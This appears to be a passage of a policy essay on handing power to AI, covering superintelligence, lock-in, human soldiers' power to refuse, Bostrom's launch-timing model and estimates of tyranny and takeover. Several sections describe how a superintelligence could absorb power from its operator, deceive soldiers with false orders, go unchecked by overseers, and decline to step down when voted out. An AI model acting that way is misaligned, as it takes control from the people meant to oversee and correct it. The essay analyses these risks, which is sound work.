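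Critics have also questioned whether Amodei's position is consistent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that he told The New York Times in February that he favoured letting AI take over where lives or safety are at stake. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and give orders to people. Amodei answers that letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug is very different from letting it run the world. This distinction is reasonable and explains the February remark fairly well. The prediction about leaders is harder to reconcile with it, although he could have predicted this without wanting it.

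Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, gives a reason to think the distinction won't last. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and decide where to invest. If human managers only slow it down, its owners will remove them to keep up with competitors. Once most companies have done this, the result is gradual disempowerment. Anthropic has gone some way in this direction. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's share prospectus says that Claude made over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and that each new model speeds up work on the next.

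Ball calls the belief that people are bound to lose their leading position the "silent consensus" of the industry. Many who hold it don't think the outcome is good, but they can't describe a convincing alternative. Ball rejects the belief, arguing that people's claim to direct their civilisation comes from having built it, and that a citizen doesn't lose his rights because his neighbour has better judgement. This is a good answer to Alexander's case for competent machines. But Ball's imaginary company could still dismiss its managers, and he admits it's difficult to explain how people would stay in charge alongside far more intelligent machines.

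Teslo heard the same resignation from someone who builds AI at a large laboratory. He told her that he didn't want rule by AI but saw no alternative after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could now stop. She asks when most of humanity is supposed to have consented to this. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democracy would first decide whether to build such a technology at all, whereas the companies ask the public only how it should behave. The objection applies to Amodei as much as to Alexander, since Amodei supports democratic control of a technology that no electorate has chosen.

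The belief that nobody can stop superintelligence may also comfort the people building it, because it relieves them of choosing whether to build it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and that ideologies will spread if they present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This might explain part of the resignation that Teslo describes, but the belief could still be true even if people hold it for comfort.

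Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the critics of handover have no better plan for a world with superintelligence, because every alternative he has seen would either lead to something worse, such as permanent rule by a few people, or quickly break down. For example, Barak's plan for keeping people in control needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz points out that Barak doesn't know how to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that the only plan better than handover is not to build superintelligence.

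Alexandr Wang of Meta accepts some of the premises but not the conclusion. In a post quoted by TheWrap, he finds it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, but he calls it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable. He thinks the industry could still give everyone more power over their own lives, though it would have to act very differently. He also says that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wants laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of speeding up their own research. That would slow progress somewhat, but Wang doesn't explain how people would keep control of a superintelligence once it exists.

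### Who would hold the power?

Some people argue that the first superintelligence would end democracy by default, whoever built it and however well it obeyed. Suppose the head of an American military research programme controlled it and decided to take power. If the president ordered the army to seize the data centres, the superintelligence could defeat the army, and the programme head could ignore any law Congress passed. A well-meaning official would have the same power, so democracy would continue only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed it to.

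Superintelligence might not complete lock-in if AI improved slowly and many groups had it at every stage. Each new generation would have to be too weak to overpower all the existing copies of the previous one. But the best models need enormous data centres, and giving everyone powerful AI makes it easier for criminals to misuse it.

In his later essay "Control Inversion", Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb this power instead of granting it to the official. The difference in speed alone makes this plausible. A system working a thousand times faster than the official would do the equivalent of eleven months' work while he slept for eight hours. He could set its general aims in the morning, but he couldn't follow most of what it had done or check its reports without relying on other AI. He might therefore never find out if its aims differed slightly from his.

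Which of them is right depends on how well alignment works. The official becomes a dictator if the system obeys him perfectly, but he may be a figurehead if it is less obedient. Ordinary citizens lose their power in both cases. If Aguirre is right, governments have no reason to race to build a superintelligence that would end up ruling them. By the same reasoning, a dictator who wanted to keep power would do better to stop at weaker AI, so fear of superintelligence might keep him from building it without protecting his subjects.

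*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that a world with many superintelligent systems and no single ruler would still end badly, though it might seem to avoid both problems. The paper generously assumes that the early systems are fairly kind, defences contain the dangerous ones, and the AI economy leaves Earth as a protected zone. It still predicts that most biological humans will die, or gradually die out, within 10 to 80 years, and calls the upper end of that range unrealistic.

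The argument is that digital minds can copy and alter themselves, and natural selection will favor those that care more about gaining resources, because they will leave more copies. Once all the resources in the solar system are in use, the systems that still set some aside for people will lose resources to those that don't. Suppose one AI in a million puts everything into growth. If its kind doubles every six months while the others double every twelve, the two groups will be the same size after about 20 years. If its kind needs ten months to double, this takes about 100 years.

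The outcome therefore depends on how much kindness slows growth, which might be very little. A civilisation that used all of the Sun's energy could leave Earth its sunlight by giving up about one part in two billion. But a single group that wanted that part too would endanger people if nobody could stop it. The post presents its conclusion as a moderately confident guess. One commenter doubts that anyone can plan this far ahead, any more than someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712 could have foreseen most of what followed.

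The post argues that the AI systems that care about people would need to agree on a permanent safeguard while they were still dominant. The economist Robin Hanson objects that a power able to stop every aggressive group forever might also stop most other change. The post acknowledges that the safeguard would need very good judgement about what to allow. So the attempt to have superintelligence without a ruler still produces something much like Alexander's AI guardian, with authority over other AI systems as well as people.

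### Could human soldiers keep the power to refuse?

Alexander's case for handover depends on AI soldiers replacing human ones. A president can't make that change quickly, because factories have to build the machines, a legislature has to pay for them, and human soldiers have to leave the army. This would probably take years, during which courts and voters would still have power. A law could prevent the machines needed for a coup from being built, even if it might not stop a coup that had already started.

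Human refusal to obey orders sometimes works. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Enough members got inside to vote against it, and a general later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out. Martial law lasted about six hours. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government replaced him and used other commanders. A law that keeps human soldiers would preserve the protection people have now, which is far from complete.

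*Liberty by Design* adds that even when employees obey an illegal order, one of them may still warn the public, so a plot that needs more people is more likely to be exposed. Suppose each person asked to join a coup has a 1 percent chance of warning the public beforehand. If the plotters need a thousand people, somebody almost certainly will. If they need ten, the chance of a warning is only about 10 percent. Fear and loyalty spread within a unit, so people's decisions aren't independent and the real difference would be smaller.

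An effective law would therefore have to limit the number of weapons each soldier can control, require someone on the spot to approve each use of force against people, and ban machines that could police a city by themselves. Putting one person in charge of every thousand armed drones would achieve little. Existing rules are much weaker. A Pentagon directive from 2012 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't guarantee that any particular number of people could refuse. The Pentagon has also resisted limits set by others. Dnes.bg's *Създателите на ИИ се ужасяват от това, че се превръщат в Бог* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, accused Amodei of having a "God complex" for wanting to restrict fully autonomous weapons.

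The strongest argument against such a law is that an army of people may lose to an army of machines. Governments could partly avoid this by automating weapons that are of little use against their own citizens, such as missile interceptors and underwater drones. Small armed drones are harder to deal with, because they can attack a crowd at home as easily as a trench abroad. Countries would probably need an agreement to limit them, which would raise the same problems of trust and inspection as an agreement on AI itself.

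Workers' power to refuse is even harder to preserve by law. Parliament could order a railway to keep its drivers after the trains could drive themselves, but a strike by those drivers wouldn't stop any trains. The law would protect their wages but not their bargaining power. A soldier, however, would keep his power to refuse if the weapon physically couldn't fire without him.

A limited path would help with both problems by keeping AI below the level at which it could replace most officers, officials and workers. Governments and companies would still need these people, so their refusal would still matter. *Liberty by Design* also proposes giving legislatures and courts AI tools to increase their oversight, with people still making the decisions. It advises designing the system on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. These measures are compatible with Aguirre's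 limits and offer an alternative to handover that Alexander's five steps leave out.

Checks that rely on soldiers and inspectors would be much less useful after somebody built superintelligence. It could deceive soldiers with false orders and reports, or help its owner build weapons where no inspector would look. Mowshowitz is probably right that the choice would then be between rule by AI and rule by whoever commands it. Alexander's dilemma describes a world with superintelligence well, but it doesn't show that people have to build superintelligence.

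### A good ruler that nobody can remove

A handover to AI that people can't reverse is lock-in, however benevolent the AI is, because they could no longer change who ruled them. Most people would still prefer it to a permanent police state, and some might prefer it to democracy as they know it. Permanence is also part of what attracts Alexander to the idea, because AI soldiers would not protect anyone from a later government that could retrain them.

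The danger is that people would make permanent a set of values they later regret. Alexander suggests that the AI soldiers might be copies of George Washington's mind, without his base desires. Washington owned slaves throughout his adult life. If an incorruptible army had begun enforcing the American founders' idea of democracy in 1789, it might have prevented a dictatorship, but also kept women and most black Americans from voting. There is little reason to think that the values people hold in 2026 will never need correcting.

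*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), tries to avoid locking in one set of values. It proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect on moral questions, once they are aligned and well tested. Such an AI might have concluded that slavery was wrong before most of the people it ruled did. But if it reached a terrible conclusion, those people couldn't change its mind or remove it by voting, so its rule would still be locked in even though its values could change.

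Giving people the power to correct the AI brings back the original problem, because if a few engineers can retrain it, they can take over the state by doing so. But if nobody can retrain it, every mistake in its design is permanent. Constitutions face a milder form of this difficulty. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or human dignity, but Germans may still adopt a new constitution, and the judges and police who enforce the present one are people who can be persuaded.

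A compromise would be to make the AI's authority hard, but not impossible, to remove. For example, it might have to give up power if two-thirds of voters demanded this in two referendums ten years apart. A small group of plotters would then have to control public opinion for a decade, but a public that had truly changed its mind could still remove the AI. This would work only if the AI let people vote without manipulating them and stepped down even when it was sure they were wrong, and nobody yet knows how to verify that in advance. People would also need to remain able to govern themselves. After fifty years of AI running the courts, the power stations and the army, voters might still have the legal right to dismiss it, but too few people might know how to do its work.

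## What does waiting cost, and which danger should come first?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. If superintelligence could cure ageing, each year without it would mean roughly 62 million deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore argues that people now alive might live longer on average if somebody builds it fairly soon, even at a high risk that it kills everyone. He compares the decision to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will die of the disease without it.

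### Bostrom's calculation

Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy when

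(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would only raise the 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk falls to 33 percent, so a great deal depends on whether it could cure ageing.

This compares launching now with never launching. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. Let *P* be the current risk, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m* the yearly chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40. Someone who waits another year gains that year of ordinary life, plus *r* × *P* × 1,400 years because the launch is safer. But he also has a chance *m* of dying first, which costs him (1 − *P*) × 1,400 years on average. The gains and losses are equal when

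*P* = (*m* − 1/1,400) / (*m* + *r*).

People should wait until the risk falls to that level and then launch. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the level is 18.6 percent. A risk that starts at 20 percent reaches that level in eight months, and one that starts at 50 percent takes more than nine years.

Bostrom then adds discounting, which gives a year of life less weight the further away it is. This makes centuries of extra life less valuable compared with the next few decades and so favours waiting longer.

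| Risk if launched now | Risk removed each year | Best wait | Best wait with 3 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1 percent | None | None |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20 percent | 50 percent | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | 1 percent | None | 29 years |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

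Waiting is often pointless if safety research is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. Bostrom also considers that life might be twice as good after a successful launch, and that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he includes both, along with discounting, the best wait is 8.4 years for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Even in this more cautious version, the launch would still carry about a 21 percent risk of killing everyone.

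Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after human-level AI becomes available, because researchers can then study the real system. In one example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, and 5 percent or less after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. It can even make sense to hurry towards human-level AI and then pause, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If human-level AI were five years away and the initial risk were 20 percent, the best plan would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

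This is nearly the opposite of a limited path, which would stop AI development before it got so close to superintelligence. It also depends on somebody being able to pause at the last moment. Bostrom admits that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and Christiano argues for slowing down now partly because theft could make it impossible to pause later.

### A death rate that is too high

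The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes everyone has the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people. But 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.76 percent of the population. The figures differ because most people's chance of dying is low now and will be much higher when they are old.

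With 0.76 percent in the formula instead of 2.5 percent, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent. Starting from 20 percent and cutting it by a tenth each year, this takes about 11 years instead of eight months. The true wait would be slightly shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the corrected number implies a delay of about ten years, without giving any weight to future generations.

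The best time to launch also depends on age. On these assumptions, an 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should accept any risk below about 48 percent, while a healthy 20-year-old has very little reason to hurry. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the sick and the poor would favour an earlier launch. He also worries that a delay might never end. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone.

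### Whose lives count, and who decides?

The paper considers only people alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, along with stranger possibilities such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. Leaving out future generations matters a great deal, because humanity continues after 62 million people die of ordinary causes in a year, but if everybody dies, nobody will ever be born again. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

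In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader tested how much the result depends on this choice by rerunning the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, but the risk of extinction falls from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the wait is at least 28 years in every case he examined in which safety research makes progress. These sacrifices amount to many years, but people who made them would still expect to live far longer than anyone does today.

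Bostrom's main calculations also leave out lock-in. Another commenter objected that superintelligence might put a few people permanently in charge of everyone else, which could be worse than death. To add this to the simplest model, suppose that with probability *y* people live for 1,400 years under a tyranny in which each year is as bad as an ordinary year is good. Launching is then worthwhile only if *x* + 2*y* is below about 97 percent. With a 50 percent risk of extinction, a 24 percent risk of such a tyranny would be enough to make launching a mistake. Longer lives would make the tyranny much worse, just as they make success more attractive.

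In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström rejects the whole approach. He argues that most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that they would be appalled by an offer of a chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's people, and he calls it shockingly elitist that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also fears that politicians will treat Bostrom's paper as a guide to policy.

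His guess about what people would say is plausible, but he cites no survey. A defender of Bostrom's focus on existing people points to a finding by Schubert and colleagues that people asked in the most straightforward way didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad. The point about consent doesn't depend on such surveys. A patient can refuse an operation that would probably lengthen his life, and one person's decision to go ahead with superintelligence could kill everyone else. But people dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure haven't consented to a long delay either, so a fair vote would have to cover both dangers.

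When commenters raised similar criticism, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend this perspective as the correct one overall, and that he sees it as one part of a more complicated view. That is reasonable for a philosopher, and his paper says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But anyone who uses it to argue for speed has to defend the assumptions he set aside.

### Could weaker AI deliver the medicine?

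Another commenter calls the paper's central choice a false dichotomy and, like Aguirre, thinks people could get very ambitious benefits from AI without building superintelligence. A different reader complained that the paper neglected other ways to extend life. A defender of the paper pointed to its section on shifting mortality, which considers medical progress without superintelligence.

The critics and the defender each have a point. In Bostrom's example with a 50 percent initial risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if the yearly death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, and to almost 15 years with a lower discount rate. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people could still expect to be alive. But he never estimates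 how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than most of the factors he models in detail.

Narrow AI has produced some results in medicine, but nothing on that scale. The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target and design a drug, rentosertib, for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients, divided among four groups, and it mainly tested safety. Researchers at MIT also used AI to design antibiotics that worked against resistant bacteria in mice.

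The evidence is better for diagnosis. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI helped radiologists find 29 percent more breast cancers at screening and reduced their scan-reading work by 44 percent. Women in the AI group had about 12 percent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though this difference could be due to chance. The trial hasn't shown whether the AI prevents deaths, and finding cancer earlier doesn't always save a life.

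Smaller medical gains from weaker AI would also reduce deaths during a delay, though none of this suggests that such AI is about to cure ageing. If medicine halved the present yearly death rate to 0.38 percent, the formula's recommended wait in the example with a 20 percent risk would rise from 11 years to about 19. Many gains of this kind require trials, clinics and money as much as intelligence. Bostrom says that even with AI just below superintelligence, trials and distribution would stop death rates from falling quickly. The same obstacles might slow a superintelligence's treatments, although even a ten-year delay in their arrival would barely change his 97 percent figure.

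Far fewer people would therefore die under a limited path that includes medical AI than under a ban on all advanced AI. If superintelligence would have produced cures sooner, some people would still die waiting for them. The medicine developed on the limited path might also keep dictators alive.

### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. A state risk accumulates as long as a situation lasts, like the danger of nuclear war while countries have nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as launching the first superintelligence. Waiting can reduce a step risk by giving people time to prepare, but it exposes them to state risks for longer.

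For example, suppose launching now has a 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, while 20 years of safety research would cut this to 10 percent. During those 20 years there is also a chance *h* each year of another irreversible disaster, such as a devastating engineered pandemic or a permanent dictatorship. The chance of coming through safely is 75 percent with an immediate launch and 0.9 × (1 − *h*)^20 with a wait. Waiting is better if

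(1 − *h*)^20 > 0.75 / 0.9,

which means that *h* must be below about 0.9 percent a year. At 0.5 percent, waiting gives an 81 percent chance of a good outcome, and at 1 percent it gives only 74 percent. Over the whole 20 years, the break-even point corresponds to a one-in-six chance of disaster.

Lock-in therefore counts against waiting, unless the limited path makes it less likely. Suppose pandemics and war contribute 0.4 percent to *h* and lock-in contributes 0.3. The total is 0.7 percent, so waiting is better. If the inspectors and emergency powers needed to enforce the limit raise lock-in's share to 0.6 percent, the total becomes 1 percent and launching is better. But launching may also lead to lock-in. If launching carried a 10 percent chance that the AI's owners would seize permanent power, and 20 years of better laws would halve that chance, the break-even point would rise to about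 1.2 percent.

Whether waiting is better also depends on how much safer it makes the launch. If 20 years of work reduced the risk only from 25 to 20 percent, waiting would be the worse choice whenever *h* exceeded about 0.3 percent. Safety researchers could make this little progress if they had no powerful systems to study, which is one reason Bostrom prefers a late pause.

Published estimates suggest that *h* is well below these limits. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, which together come to about 0.035 percent a year. But these figures date from 2020, before AI could help novices with laboratory work or break into well-defended networks, and they don't include dictatorship. The true risk from pandemics and nuclear war would have to be about 25 times higher than Ord's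 estimate to reach the break-even point by itself.

Cheating could be a bigger problem. Suppose that each year of the wait, there is a 3 percent chance that somebody breaks the limit and secretly launches superintelligence, with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe because the project is rushed. Over 20 years, a secret launch is about 46 percent likely. The chance of a good outcome is then about 72 percent, even if *h* is zero, which is worse than launching now. If the yearly chance of a secret launch is 2 percent, the chance of a good outcome is about 77 percent, and waiting is still slightly better. A long limit can therefore be worse than no limit if some people break it and they are more reckless than those who obey it.

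Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival faces the same trade-off, except that ordinary deaths don't count. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which people should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing by a larger percentage each year than the yearly background danger. If that danger is 0.1 percent a year and research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, they should wait until the launch risk falls below 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes about 29 years.

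### How likely are tyranny and takeover?

The most detailed estimate for permanent tyranny comes from Stephen Clare, who wrote the guide to stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours. In an earlier version, he multiplied three probabilities:

- a 10 percent chance that an AI system gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage,
- a 3 percent chance that a totalitarian state invents it first, or that the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian,
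- a 1 percent chance that this state uses it to make its rule perpetual.

The result is 0.003 percent, or about 1 in 30,000. Critics thought this was far too low. One asked why the state would need a decisive advantage from the start, and whether a democracy or a corporation could acquire the AI first and become totalitarian later. David Althaus, who has written about the dangers of malevolent leaders, doubted that other countries would reliably resist such a regime, because autocracies often cooperate. Autocracies already control perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the world economy and could keep a similar share of the future. Althaus thinks there may be more than a 1 percent chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls a significant part of the future.

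By September 2025, 80,000 Hours had changed the calculation. It now gives a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible within roughly a century, a 25 percent chance that somebody tries to use it, and a 5 percent chance that they succeed. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.3 percent, a hundred times the earlier figure. The estimate that somebody tries still looks low, since many rulers have wanted to stay in power for ever and only one would have to try. Raising it to 90 percent would bring the total to about 1.1 percent. The chance of success is much harder to judge because nobody has ever made their rule permanent.

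Caplan's estimate is higher but covers a much longer period. He gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25 percent if only one country remains. By his estimates, the world's political structure matters more than any particular technology. A limit enforced by rival states inspecting each other should therefore worry him much less than one enforced by a world government.

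Estimates of AI takeover are generally much higher. In Christiano and Wiblin, Christiano puts the chance at about 50 percent if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the difference in wording alone may have doubled the median.

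| Source | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, earlier version | Perpetual totalitarian rule using AI | At some point | 0.003 percent |
| 80,000 Hours, revised | Permanent rule by a leader or group | About a century | 0.3 percent |
| Althaus | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of the future | Indefinitely | Perhaps over 1 percent |
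| Caplan | A totalitarian world government that lasts a thousand years | Emerges within a thousand years | 5 percent |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | Any time | 5 percent (median) |
| Christiano | AI takeover | If developers go as fast as they can | About 50 percent |

The estimates in this table rest on different assumptions and count different events, so they don't rank the dangers. Christiano's figure assumes reckless development, and he expects better policies to reduce the risk. Clare's figure already allows for resistance by other countries. Clare counts only rule that lasts indefinitely, so his estimate would exclude a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power for 80 years. Christiano counts any permanent loss of control to AI, whether or not most people die, so some of the takeovers he counts would be lock-ins by the definition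 used here. The events can also cause each other, for example if a dictator arms badly aligned machines.

All of these numbers are personal judgements, including those people get by multiplying three guesses, which are no more reliable than the guesses themselves. The estimates give some reason to think that takeover is likelier than perpetual world tyranny if companies race to superintelligence. They give hardly any information about whether takeover is likelier than a long national dictatorship, because none of them covers that.

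### First, likeliest, worst and most preventable

The danger that comes first may not be the most likely or the worst. AI-assisted repression already exists, and a long dictatorship may need weaker AI than a takeover would. But permanent tyranny probably requires AI at about human level. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt could succeed as early as 2027, so a takeover might happen before any tyranny becomes permanent.

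The most likely danger depends on what people do. If developers race, the estimates suggest it is takeover. If a limit holds, takeover becomes much less likely, and tyranny, war and pandemics make up a larger share of the remaining danger. Their share could grow even if their probability fell, so a larger share wouldn't show that the limit had made them more likely.

Extinction is certainly permanent, while people have recovered from every tyranny so far. But a permanent tyranny might be worse than extinction if it kept enormous numbers of people in misery. Althaus worries especially about fanatics who think it right to make their enemies suffer. In a small pilot survey, he found that 22 percent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that people should create hell to punish sinners if it didn't exist. Agreeing with a survey statement is very different from acting on it, but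 the result is a reason not to assume that every ruler would be kind, even if kindness required no sacrifice.

How much we can reduce each danger matters most for deciding what to do next. If a sum of money could cut a 20 percent danger by a tenth, it would remove 2 percentage points of risk. If the same sum could halve a 5 percent danger, it would remove 2.5 points, so the smaller danger should get the money. 80,000 Hours knows of nobody who works full time on stable totalitarianism, and estimates that between $10 million and $100 million a year is spent on loosely related work. The first few people to study it might therefore achieve a lot, although 80,000 Hours also considers progress difficult, because individuals can rarely influence wars, revolutions or successions.

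Some precautions also have a deadline. A law that keeps human soldiers in the chain of command, for example, has to pass before machines replace them. Work on aligning superintelligence has a deadline too, but a limit can postpone it. If a dictatorship comes first, its ruler will decide how much of the extra time to use, and he may care more that the AI obeys him than that it is safe for everyone else.
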